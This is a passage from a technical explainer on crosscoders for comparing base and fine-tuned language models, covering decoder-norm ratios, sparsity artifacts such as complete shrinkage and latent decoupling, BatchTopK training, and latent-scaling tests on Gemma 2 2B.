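Ranking latents by relative decoder norm always puts some at the top, even when the two models are identical. Kassem and colleagues measured how far the scores spread in that case by training their modified crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Among the latents that were free to differ between the models, scores ranged only from 0.492 to 0.506, so no latent's two norms differed by more than about 3%. This suggests that training noise alone doesn't produce large gaps. But the test was easy because both copies produced exactly the same activations. A fine-tuned model's activations differ slightly from the base model's almost everywhere, and the test didn't measure how far scores spread under those conditions.

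### The angle between the two decoder vectors

R and Δnorm use only the lengths of the decoder vectors. Two vectors of equal length can point in different directions, and the usual measure of this is their cosine similarity:

cosᵢ = (dᵢᵇ · dᵢᶠ) / (‖dᵢᵇ‖ ‖dᵢᶠ‖)

A latent with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) has an R of 0.5 and counts as shared. The cosine similarity of these vectors is −1, so whenever the latent fires, it adds opposite vectors to the two reconstructions.

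Much smaller angles also matter. If two decoder vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, they are about 26 degrees apart, and their difference has length √(2 − 1.8) ≈ 0.45. If a latent's vectors instead point in the same direction but have lengths 1 and 0.6, their difference has length only 0.4, yet the latent's Δnorm is 0.7, which puts it outside the shared band. Measured by the length of this difference, a latent at the centre of the shared band can differ more between the models than one outside it.

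In Claude 3 Sonnet, a few thousand shared latents had very low or negative similarity, about as many as there were in either group of exclusive latents. If Lindsey and colleagues are right that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these latents represent differently, a large part of what fine-tuning changed was among the latents labelled shared.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller models, with similarities that peaked near 1 and spread broadly down to negative values. Shared latents with low similarity often fired in specific contexts and tended to respond to a single token, whereas many exclusive latents fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. The low-similarity latents may therefore be easier to interpret than the exclusive ones. In their artificial data, rotating the directions of the shared concepts further apart lowered the similarities of the learned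 decoder vectors. This supports reading a low similarity as a sign that the two models represent the same concept along different directions, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model also uses the concept differently.

The number of shared latents with a similarity of 0.9 or less depends on the crosscoder, even for the same pair of models and the same layer. The percentages that Minder and colleagues report for Gemma 2 2B imply about 5,400 such latents in the L1 crosscoder and about 24,000 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. A threshold on similarity would need to be chosen as carefully as one on the norms.

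The angle between a latent's two decoder vectors gives little information when the latent is exclusive, because one of the vectors has almost no length. It also gives little information when the models come from different families, because their activation vectors have unrelated coordinates. Comparing angles makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version because the fine-tuned model inherits the base model's coordinates.

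### When one model has larger activations

Both scores also depend on the overall size of each model's activations. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing except to make every activation vector k times as long. Each fine-tuned decoder vector would then have to be k times as long as its base counterpart, and every shared latent would have the scores

R = k/(1 + k) and Δnorm = 1 − 1/(2k)

If the fine-tuned activations are 10% longer than the base model's, the peak of the shared group moves from 0.5 to 0.52 on R and to 0.55 on Δnorm. If they are 25% longer, the peak moves to 0.56 on R and 0.60 on Δnorm, and a latent that is otherwise identical in the two models sits at the edge of the shared band that Minder and colleagues use.

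The shift also affects the exclusive labels. Suppose a latent's base norm would be 24% of its fine-tuned norm if both models had activations of the same size. With k = 1.25, the ratio falls to 19% and the latent is labelled fine-tuned-only. For a base-only latent whose fine-tuned norm would be 18% of its base norm, the ratio rises to 22.5% and the latent loses its label. Larger activations in the fine-tuned model therefore increase the fine-tuned-only count and reduce the base-only count, even though no concept has appeared or disappeared.

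Minder and colleagues observed such a shift in Gemma 2 2B. The chat model's activations are larger, which shifts the whole histogram of Δnorm to the right. They interpret this as the chat model amplifying the representations it shares with the base model. The shift could explain some of the imbalance in their L1 crosscoder, which has 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones.

Researchers can remove most of the effect by rescaling the activations before training so that both models' vectors have the same average length. Lindsey and colleagues took a similar step with their crosscoder for an 18-layer model, normalizing each layer's activations separately. Rescaling loses little if the change in size is uniform, because transformer layers normalize their input before using it. But a single scaling factor equalizes only the average. If fine-tuning enlarged only a few strong directions,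 rescaling would shrink every other concept in the fine-tuned model and push the latents for those concepts toward the base side. It is therefore worth checking where the shared peak lies before applying any fixed cutoff.

### Following the norms across many checkpoints

A crosscoder can have a decoder for each of several checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. With two checkpoints, R works as before. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, assign the later checkpoint to R = 1. They also trained crosscoders on three pretraining checkpoints at a time, using Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, which are open models with about a billion parameters each.

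They wanted to know which latents help a model make verbs agree with their subjects. R was of limited use because it scores every latent, whether or not it is relevant to the task. They therefore kept the form of the ratio but replaced each checkpoint's norm with the size of an estimated effect: how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if they set the latent's activation to zero. A latent's score for a checkpoint is the size of this effect divided by the sum of the sizes at all the checkpoints.

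A decoder norm measures how much a latent adds to the reconstruction, but it can't show whether the model relies on that contribution for a given task. In Pythia, for example, one latent that responds to "man", usually as a singular noun, mattered for the task early and late in training but hardly at all in between. It scored 0.52 after 1 billion tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion.

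With dozens of checkpoints, researchers can plot a latent's decoder norms as a curve. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this for 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from random initialization to the end of pretraining at step 143,000, using crosscoders with up to 98,304 latents. They argue that if a concept is missing at a checkpoint, both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty will push the latent's decoder norm for that checkpoint toward zero. They also compared the norms with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations, and concluded that the norm can be used as a proxy for a concept's strength.

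Most of the curves followed one of two patterns. Some latents were present in the untrained model, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Among the second kind, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

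Only the shape of a curve of a latent's decoder norms is meaningful. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) makes this point about a related dictionary for the unembedding, the matrix that converts a model's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. The curve's height is arbitrary because multiplying all of a latent's decoder norms by the same factor can leave the fit unchanged. Ge and colleagues rescale each curve to a maximum of 1 in their plots.

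They also measure a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its norm exceeds 0.3. They report that most latents that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A threshold like this needs the same rescaling.

The decoder vectors also changed direction, which a plot of their norms alone would not show. Around step 1,000, most of them turned sharply, ending up nearly at right angles to their previous directions. They rotated more slowly after that, and their directions at the end of training were still clearly similar to those just after the turn.

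## How the sparsity rule decides which decoder norms vanish

A decoder vector's norm depends on the sparsity rule as well as on the two models. In an L1 crosscoder, the penalty pushes every decoder norm toward zero. This removes small leftover norms when a model lacks a concept, but the penalty pushes just as hard when the concept is present but weak. Whether the smaller of a latent's two decoder norms shrinks to zero depends on how the penalty combines them.

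### Adding two norms or taking one

The sparsity penalty in the L1 crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder norms. It could instead use the single norm that an SAE on stacked vectors would use, √(‖dᵢᵇ‖² + ‖dᵢᶠ‖²). Lindsey and colleagues note that the single norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, but they used the sum in all their experiments. They would consider the single norm only where researchers need neither to find model-specific latents nor to compare the loss with that of separate SAEs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that the sum encourages exclusive latents, which the single norm doesn't produce.

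A small illustration shows why. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model, and one latent represents it with an activation fixed at 1. Let p be the latent's fine-tuned decoder norm and q its base decoder norm, with both vectors pointing in the right direction. With squared error and a penalty weight of 0.6, the sum-of-norms loss is

(1 − p)² + (0.3 − q)² + 0.6 (p + q)

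Here p and q occur in separate terms, so each has its own optimum. Lengthening the fine-tuned vector adds 0.6 per unit to the sparsity penalty and reduces the error by 2(1 − p) per unit. These rates are equal at p = 0.7, so that is the optimum. Lengthening the base vector also adds 0.6 per unit to the penalty, but it reduces the error by only 2(0.3 − q) per unit, which is 0.6 at q = 0 and less for any q > 0. The optimum is therefore q = 0.

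The single-norm loss is

(1 − p)² + (0.3 − q)² + 0.6 √(p² + q²)

This penalty depends only on the length of the combined vector (p, q), so it shortens the vector without changing its direction. The true vector (1, 0.3) has a length of about 1.04. The penalty shortens it by 0.3, which leaves about 71% of each component.

| | Fine-tuned norm | Base norm | R | Δnorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
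| Sum of norms | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Single norm | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

With the sum of norms, the latent is labeled fine-tuned-only, although the base model has the concept at almost a third of the fine-tuned model's strength. The single norm preserves the true ratio, so the latent falls between the bands that Minder and colleagues use for shared and exclusive latents.

The difference arises because the sum adds 0.6 to the penalty for each extra unit of base norm, however short the base vector is. Under the single norm, that rate falls toward zero as the base vector becomes short relative to the fine-tuned one, and at the optimum above it is only about 0.17.

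*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a consistent result on Pythia-1.4B. It compares crosscoders on four pairs of activations: two identical copies of layer 12, the same copies with the strongest direction doubled in one of them, layer 12 against layer 16, and layer 12 at two points in training. With cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.9, the runs with a joint penalty or a TopK rule had no exclusive latents. Zero is certainly correct for the identical copies, but nobody knows the correct number for the other pairs, and layer 16 could well contain concepts that the model has not yet computed at layer 12. A rule that never produces exclusive latents cannot find real ones, even though it avoids false ones.

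### Complete shrinkage

Before anyone trained a crosscoder, researchers knew that an L1 penalty distorts activation strengths. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the penalty keeps most of an SAE's latents off, as intended, but also lowers the activations of the latents that are on. This happens because a slightly weaker activation reduces the penalty with little loss of accuracy. The result is shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of how strongly each concept is present.

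*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures the effect with a test that Gao and others proposed. The test freezes the decoder and which latents are active, then readjusts only the activation values to minimize the reconstruction error. In an L1 SAE, this raised the values by nearly a quarter on average. In a TopK SAE, it also improved the reconstruction a little, but the average value didn't change because no penalty had pushed the values in one direction.

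When the sparsity penalty shrinks a latent in an SAE, the latent still represents its concept. In a crosscoder, the same penalty can shrink one model's decoder vector to zero, which removes the concept from that model's side of the dictionary. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In the illustration, the fine-tuned decoder vector loses 30% of its length and the base decoder vector loses all of it. The base model's reconstruction then omits the concept, so the concept ends up in the reconstruction error, where a later test can look for it.

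With squared error, an activation of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.6, the sum-of-norms penalty subtracts 0.3 from each norm and stops at zero. The same subtraction matters less when a concept is strong. In each row below, the base model has the concept at 30% of its fine-tuned strength, so an undistorted Δnorm would be 0.85:

| Strength, fine-tuned | Strength, base | Learned norms | Δnorm |
|---|---|---|---|
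| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 and 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.7 and 0.3 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.7 and 0.9 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 3 | 9.7 and 2.7 | 0.86 |

At a cutoff of 0.9, only the first two latents would count as exclusive to the fine-tuned model, even though fine-tuning strengthened all four concepts by the same factor. Weak concepts are therefore the most likely to be falsely labeled exclusive.

Because the penalty also acts on averages, the base norm can be zero even for a concept that the base model uses quite strongly, but less often. If the base model has the concept at strength 0.6 on half of the tokens where the latent fires, and lacks it on the other half, the average is again 0.3 and the base norm is again zero.

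Complete shrinkage may also explain some of the neat separation in the first histograms. Suppose that many concepts have strength 1 in the fine-tuned model, and that their strengths in the base model are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The penalty gives 30% of them a base norm of exactly zero, so they form a distinct group at the edge of the histogram even though the underlying strengths have no gap. Minder and colleagues use a cutoff that is meant to include latents whose base norm is at most 20% of the fine-tuned norm. After shrinkage, the cutoff here includes every concept with a base strength up to 0.44.

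Minder and colleagues conclude that the three clear groups in an L1 crosscoder are an artifact of the loss. The histogram's shape alone isn't enough to establish this, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also obtained three groups from artificial data in which some concepts did belong to only one model.

A penalty weight of 0.6 keeps the arithmetic simple, but real crosscoders use other values and sometimes another error term. Minder and colleagues used a weight of about 0.04 and an error term of half the unsquared length of each model's error. Let s be the concept's strength in the base model and E the length of the base model's whole error on the tokens where the latent fires. If the rest of the error is unrelated to the concept, the first bit of base norm reduces the error term by s/(2E) per unit and raises the penalty by 0.04 per unit. The base norm therefore stays at zero when s is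 less than about 8% of E. Under this loss, a concept must be stronger to keep its base decoder vector when the crosscoder reconstructs the base model less accurately.

### Latent decoupling

A second error can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Take a shared latent with activation α and decoder vectors dᵇ and dᶠ. Now replace it with two latents that both fire with activation α on the same tokens. One has the decoder vector dᵇ for the base model and zero for the fine-tuned model, and the other has zero for the base model and dᶠ for the fine-tuned model. Both reconstructions stay exactly the same. So does the L1 penalty:

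one shared latent: α (‖dᵇ‖ + ‖dᶠ‖)

two exclusive latents: α ‖dᵇ‖ + α ‖dᶠ‖

Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. The pair differs from the shared latent only in L0, the number of active latents, which is 2 instead of 1. An L1 penalty doesn't count active latents, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent. Yet a researcher reading the norms of the pair would conclude that one concept had vanished during fine-tuning and another had appeared.

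If both decoder vectors have length 1, the single-norm penalty is about 1.41α for a shared latent and 2α for a pair of exclusive latents. The 29% lower penalty for the shared latent discourages decoupling, but it could also lead training to merge two concepts that only partly overlap. Such merging may be one reason exclusive latents are missing under this penalty.

In the simplest case, the pair's only disadvantage under L1 is that it takes up two dictionary entries instead of one. The tradeoff changes when the two models use a concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. Suppose a concept always has strength 1 and, out of 100 tokens, is active in both models on 60, only in the fine-tuned model on 20, and only in the base model on 20. The most informative dictionary has three latents, one for each situation. But two exclusive latents can reconstruct the same activations if each fires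 whenever the concept is active in its own model.

| Solution | Dictionary entries | Total penalty, before λ | Active latents, over 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, fine-tuned-only and base-only | 3 | 160 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned-only and base-only | 2 | 160 | 160 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly and incur the same L1 penalty. The second frees a dictionary entry for something else, so training an L1 crosscoder with a limited dictionary can favor it. The second solution's fine-tuned-only latent fires on 80 tokens, including 60 where the base model also represents the concept.

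In decoupling, the crosscoder may reconstruct the concept for the base model from several other latents, none of which resembles the fine-tuned-only one, rather than from a single matching latent. Either way, the concept is present in the base model's reconstruction, whereas after complete shrinkage it is in the base model's reconstruction error.

### Twin latents in Gemma 2 2B

Twins are the easiest form of decoupling to look for. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues compared the chat decoder vectors of the chat-only latents with the base decoder vectors of the base-only latents and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. These pairs involve at most 3.4% of the 3,176 chat-only latents and 7.6% of the 1,437 base-only latents.

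They then tested whether the latents in each pair fire together. For each pair, they scaled the activations by the decoder norms and found the highest value that either latent reached in the training text. They called an activation high if it exceeded 70% of this maximum. The divergence score is the share of high activations during which the other latent stayed below 30% of the maximum. A score of 0 means that the other latent was never this low during a high activation, and a score of 1 means that it always was.

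About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, some almost exclusively. Others overlapped substantially. Minder and colleagues interpret the overlapping pairs as latent decoupling, since one shared latent could have covered the tokens where both fire. They interpret the pairs that almost never fire together as concepts that both models represent along the same direction but use in different contexts.

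On the second reading, the exclusive labels reflect a real difference in use. Such a label would be a mistake to someone looking for what fine-tuning created, but it might be useful for studying when the chat model behaves differently.

Some of the pairs that seem to fire in different contexts could be one concept that is weaker in one model. The divergence score can't always separate these cases, because it compares both latents with the pair's shared maximum activation. A twin that fires on exactly the same tokens at a quarter of the strength would never reach 30% of that maximum, so the pair would score 1.

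The count of 109 could overstate or understate decoupling. It includes pairs that may differ only in where the models use a concept, and the search misses any concept that the base side reconstructs from several latents. Measuring the full extent of decoupling requires a test that examines each latent's direction in the activations.

### How BatchTopK chooses latents

If the trouble comes from penalizing strength, one remedy is to limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE does this by keeping the k largest activations at each token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead, so that complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones. Minder and colleagues adapted the method to crosscoders. Each training step works as follows:

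1. The encoder computes an activation value fᵢ for every latent at every token in the batch, just as in an L1 crosscoder.
2. Each of these values gets a score, vᵢ = fᵢ (‖dᵢᵇ‖ + ‖dᵢᶠ‖).
3. In a batch of n tokens, the n × k highest scores win. The crosscoder keeps the activation values behind them and sets all the others to zero.
4. The decoders rebuild both models' activations from the surviving values, and training reduces the reconstruction error.

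For example, suppose k = 2 and there are two tokens, the first with latent scores of 9, 8 and 7 and the second with scores of 3 and 1. TopK keeps the two highest scores at each token, so both tokens get two latents. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores overall, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one. In an SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The marker at the start of each text, which carries little information, was among the tokens with the fewest active latents.

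The score in step 2 contains the same sum of norms as the L1 penalty, but it only determines which latents are active. Both include the norms because an activation value alone depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Kassem and colleagues select latents using the encoder's values without the norms. In that version, a latent can be selected more often if its encoder weights increase, though this doesn't directly change the ratio of its two decoder norms.

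With batch-wide selection, whether a latent fires on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, the crosscoder uses a fixed threshold θ, and a latent is active wherever its score exceeds θ. Minder and colleagues set θ to the average of the lowest surviving scores from many training batches. On typical text, this leaves about k latents active per token.

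Latents that are never selected contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no signal for improving them, and they can stay dead permanently. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). It counts a latent as dead if it has not fired for a set number of tokens, typically 10 million. At each step, the 512 dead latents with the highest values are used to reconstruct what the active latents missed. The error of this second reconstruction is added to the main loss with a weight of 1/32. This trains the dead latents to represent something the dictionary still lacks, and adds about 10% to the computation. The crosscoder version applies the auxiliary loss to both models' errors.

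BatchTopK lets researchers set L0 in advance, whereas with an L1 penalty they can only adjust the penalty weight and see how many latents end up active. Minder and colleagues used a weight of 0.04 on the first pass through their Gemma data and got about 112 active latents per token, so they raised the weight to 0.041 for the second pass. Controlling L0 matters for a fair comparison because two crosscoders with different L0 could differ in their exclusive latents for that reason alone.

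### What changes for the decoder norms

BatchTopK removes the cause of complete shrinkage because, once a latent is selected, it doesn't penalize the length of the latent's decoder vectors. In the earlier illustration, the loss reduces to (1 − p)² + (0.3 − q)², which is smallest at the true strengths, p = 1.0 and q = 0.3. More generally, each decoder vector has the length that least squares gives it on the tokens where the latent is active. The base norm can still end up near zero, but only if the latent doesn't help to reconstruct the base model's activations.

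Decoupling becomes inefficient for a different reason. A shared latent takes one place in the batch, while a pair of exclusive latents that fire together takes two. In the example with 100 tokens, the two-latent solution uses 160 places and the three-latent solution uses 100. The 60 places this frees could go to latents that represent something else, so training favors the shared latent if the dictionary has room for the third entry.

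The exclusive groups shrank dramatically in practice. For the same models, layer and text, with L0 near 100 in both cases, Minder and colleagues counted:

| Label in Gemma 2 2B | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

BatchTopK crosscoders also found far fewer exclusive latents in comparisons of other models. For Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version, the L1 crosscoder had 2,442 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 97. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a version with further reinforcement learning, the counts of fine-tuned-only latents were 59 and 0. Most exclusive labels in an L1 crosscoder therefore depend on the sparsity rule. The counts alone don't establish which rule is more accurate, which Minder and colleagues tested separately with latent scaling. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*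 (2026), a survey, also concludes that such a comparison depends on the crosscoder's training objective as well as on the models.

Minder and colleagues also looked for twins in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Because it had only five base-only latents, they compared the chat-only latents with every latent whose Δnorm was below 0.6. No pair had a similarity above 0.9. This is modest evidence, because even at the rate found in the L1 crosscoder, 134 chat-only latents would have only about five twins.

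Later projects have mostly adopted BatchTopK. Kassem and colleagues chose it to avoid shrinkage and decoupling. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which trains crosscoders on several models at once, uses it both to avoid the artifacts of L1 and to keep the number of active latents more stable when the models' activations differ in scale.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a blog post about the same experiments, attributes both errors to the L1 penalty measuring total activation strength instead of the number of active latents. It suggests that any rule that targets that number directly, such as TopK or JumpReLU (which gives each latent its own learned threshold), would probably work too.

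A tanh penalty is less certain to prevent complete shrinkage. It levels off as a contribution grows, so it penalizes a strong contribution no more than a moderate one. According to *Learning to Read Out*, which uses such a penalty, this avoids pushing active contributions toward zero. But tanh is almost a straight line near zero. If a crosscoder applied it to each model's contribution separately, it would push a weak base contribution toward zero almost as steadily as L1 does, and could still shrink it completely.

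### The remaining bias toward shared latents

BatchTopK is biased in the opposite direction, towards shared latents. Suppose one place is left in the batch and two latents could fill it. A shared latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, while an exclusive latent would reduce it by 1.0 in only one model. Training favours the shared latent because its total gain is 1.2 rather than 1.0, even though the exclusive latent represents the larger effect on a single model.

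The L1 penalty partly offsets this advantage, because a shared latent incurs the penalty in both models. If the penalty is c for each model that a latent writes to, the net gain in the example is 1.2 − 2c for the shared latent and 1.0 − c for the exclusive one, so the exclusive latent is better once c exceeds 0.2. Under BatchTopK, a latent takes up one place whether it writes to one model or two. The selection score also favors shared latents, because if all the decoder vectors have length 1, an exclusive latent needs twice the activation of a shared latent to get the same score.

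Jiralerspong and Bricken saw signs of this bias in artificial data. They generated activations for two simulated models from 2,048 known concepts, with 2.5% of them exclusive to each model. They then trained a standard BatchTopK crosscoder and two modified designs, and all three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Concepts that start late may still be learned, but shared concepts have an advantage in competing for both the crosscoder's limited number of latents and the limited number of activations it can keep per batch.

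An L1 crosscoder tends to label too many latents exclusive, while a BatchTopK crosscoder may fail to learn a latent for a concept that is specific to one model. If a BatchTopK crosscoder has no exclusive latents, that is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning added nothing.

Minder and colleagues tried two variants of BatchTopK to find more genuinely specific latents. The first replaced the sum of the decoder norms in the score with the norm of the concatenated decoder vectors. When the two vectors have equal norms, this lowers a shared latent's advantage in the score from a factor of 2 to about 1.41. It brought no improvement. The change affects only which latents BatchTopK keeps active, and the decoders still learn from the same reconstruction error.

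The second variant removed the competition between the models. It gave each model its own budget of k latents per token and ranked latents separately for each model, by activation times that model's decoder norm, so a latent could be active for one model and off for the other. Minder and colleagues expected this to keep shared concepts from crowding out chat-specific ones. The variant produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling also increased, and the number of latents that passed their test for being genuinely chat-specific did not rise.

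With a separate budget for each model, the sparsity rule no longer discourages decoupling, just as the L1 penalty did not. A shared latent takes one place in the base model's budget and one in the chat model's, and a pair of exclusive latents takes the same two places. Minder and colleagues concluded that the bias toward shared latents in standard BatchTopK helps prevent false chat-only latents.

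## Testing the labels with latent scaling

Training sets the decoder norms, so the sparsity rule can distort them. The models' activations don't depend on how the crosscoder was trained, so a researcher can check an exclusive label by measuring how strongly the latent's direction is present in each model's activations. Minder and colleagues do this with a test called latent scaling, introduced in the earlier workshop paper *Latent Scaling Robustly Identifies Chat-Specific Latents in Crosscoders*. They took the idea from Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey, who had rescaled SAE latents to undo shrinkage.

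### Fitting the multipliers

Take a chat-only latent with chat decoder vector d, and let fₜ be its activation at token t. The test has four steps:

1. Pick a target vector yₜ for each token from the base model, such as its activation vector.
2. Find the single number β that brings β fₜ d as close as possible to yₜ over all tokens, measured by squared distance.
3. Repeat the fit with the chat model's target vectors, keeping the same activations and the same decoder vector.
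4. Divide the base multiplier by the chat multiplier.

A ratio near 0 means the latent's direction is missing from the base model when the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means the direction is equally present in both models.

The best β has a simple formula. The total squared distance is

β² ‖d‖² Σₜ fₜ² − 2β Σₜ fₜ (d · yₜ) + Σₜ ‖yₜ‖²

and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σₜ fₜ (d · yₜ) / (‖d‖² Σₜ fₜ²)

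When the latent is off, fₜ = 0 and the token's terms in both sums are zero, so only tokens where the latent fires affect the result.

Minder and colleagues explain the formula with a simplified case. Suppose that d has length 1, that the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, and that the target contains the concept either at strength α or not at all. Then

β = α × (share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present)

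A model's multiplier is the concept's strength times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on ten tokens. The chat model has the concept at strength 1 on all ten, so its multiplier is 1. The base model has it at strength 0.6 on four of them, which gives a multiplier of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and a base-to-chat ratio of 0.24. The ratio would be the same if the base model had the concept at strength 0.24 on all ten tokens, so the test can't distinguish a concept that is weak in the base model from one that is present on fewer tokens.

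When a latent's activations vary in strength, the stronger ones have more influence on the base multiplier. Suppose a latent fires on four tokens, with activations 3, 1, 1 and 1, so that Σ fₜ² = 12. If the base model has the concept at full strength only on the three weak tokens, the base multiplier is 3/12 = 0.25. If it has the concept at full strength only on the strong token, the multiplier is 9/12 = 0.75. A latent can therefore pass the test even if the base model has its concept on most of the tokens where it fires.

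### One ratio for each error

Fitting the raw activations would detect both complete shrinkage and latent decoupling but wouldn't distinguish them. After complete shrinkage, the concept is in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas after decoupling it is in the reconstruction itself. Minder and colleagues therefore run the fit twice, with different targets.

For the error ratio, the target is the activation vector minus the constant vector and the contributions of all the other latents. In the chat model, this target still contains the tested latent's own contribution, so the multiplier should be about 1. For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model's activation vector.

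The two worked examples from the previous section show why the test needs both the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio. In the complete-shrinkage example, a concept had strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model, and the L1 penalty shrank the decoder norms to 0.7 and 0. The base error contains the concept at strength 0.3, so the base multiplier is 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43. The fine-tuned model's multiplier is 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. The error ratio is therefore 0.3, the true ratio of the strengths, which the decoder norms did not show. The reconstruction ratio is 0 because the base reconstruction omits the concept.

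In the decoupling example, a fine-tuned-only latent fired on 80 tokens, and on 60 of them a base-only latent reconstructed the same concept for the base model. The reconstruction ratio is 60/80 = 0.75. The error ratio is 0, because the base-only latent leaves nothing unexplained.

| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept missing from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage (example) | 0.3 | 0 |
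| Latent decoupling (example) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Shared, with identical decoder vectors | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The second threshold is looser because latents overlap. Suppose a shared latent fires on the same tokens and adds 0.3 along d to each model's reconstruction. The base reconstruction then contains 0.3 along d and the chat reconstruction contains 1.3, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.23 even though the base model lacks the concept.

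To check that the ratios reflect gains in accuracy, they also measured how much each rescaled latent in the L1 crosscoder reduced the squared error in each model. The ratio of these two reductions closely tracked the ratio of the multipliers.

### The two crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues ran the test on their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders for Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder has 73,728 latents, of which about 100 are active per token. They fitted the multipliers on 50 million tokens of training text, which took about six hours per crosscoder on an H100. For comparison, they computed the same ratios for a sample of shared latents.

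In the L1 crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of many chat-only latents fell in the same range as those of the shared latents, a sign of decoupling. Some error ratios reached about 0.5, a sign of complete shrinkage. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the chat-only latents did not overlap with those of the shared latents, and the error ratios were close to zero.

With a cutoff of 0.6, 2,132 of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder were falsely labeled (67.1%), compared with 1 of 134 in the BatchTopK crosscoder (0.7%). A latent can be below 0.6 and still miss the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, so the share of L1 labels that fail the full test is at least 67.1% and probably higher.

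By this count, the L1 crosscoder still has more chat-only latents that aren't false, with 1,044 against the BatchTopK crosscoder's 133. A crosscoder could also get a low false rate by labelling few latents chat-only, so Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that had the highest Δnorm. At every threshold they tried, more BatchTopK latents than L1 latents had both ratios below the threshold.

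They also described individual latents that they could interpret, including these:

| What the latent responds to | Crosscoder | Δnorm | Rank by Δnorm | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information from the user | BatchTopK | 0.953 | 1 of 134 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| Requests for harmful instructions | BatchTopK | 0.936 | 7 of 134 | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| Questions about the model's own feelings | BatchTopK | 0.918 | 47 of 134 | −0.02 | 0.43 |
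| A refusal the model has just given | BatchTopK | 0.902 | 122 of 134 | 0.025 | 0.061 |
| Requests beyond the model's knowledge | L1 | 0.945 | 2,598 of 3,176 | 0.043 | 0.243 |
| Requests that need reinterpreting | L1 | 0.903 | 3,143 of 3,176 | 0.050 | 0.300 |
| Complex ethical questions | L1 | 0.964 | 1,963 of 3,176 | 0.197 | 0.590 |

The L1 latents for reinterpreting requests and for the limits of the model's knowledge pass the test comfortably, yet they rank near the bottom of the chat-only group by Δnorm. The latent for ethical questions fails on its reconstruction ratio, although its meaning is clear and Minder and colleagues found it interesting. A latent that fails can still be useful, since failing means that the base model has much of the same direction.

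The two highest Δnorm values among the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are 0.953 and 0.949. Even the latent with the highest value has a base decoder vector 9% as long as its chat decoder vector. Raising the Δnorm cutoff from 0.9 to 0.95 would reduce the chat-only group from 134 latents to one, and the cutoff that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used, 0.95 on R, would leave none.

### How far the norms and the ratios agree

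Across the BatchTopK latents, Δnorm correlated with the error ratio at 0.87 and with the reconstruction ratio at 0.73. (These are presumably magnitudes, since a high Δnorm should go with a low ratio.) Minder and colleagues conclude that Δnorm is a valid stand-in for chat-specificity in a BatchTopK crosscoder. Agreement was poor in the L1 crosscoder, where the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios were not the ones with the highest Δnorm.

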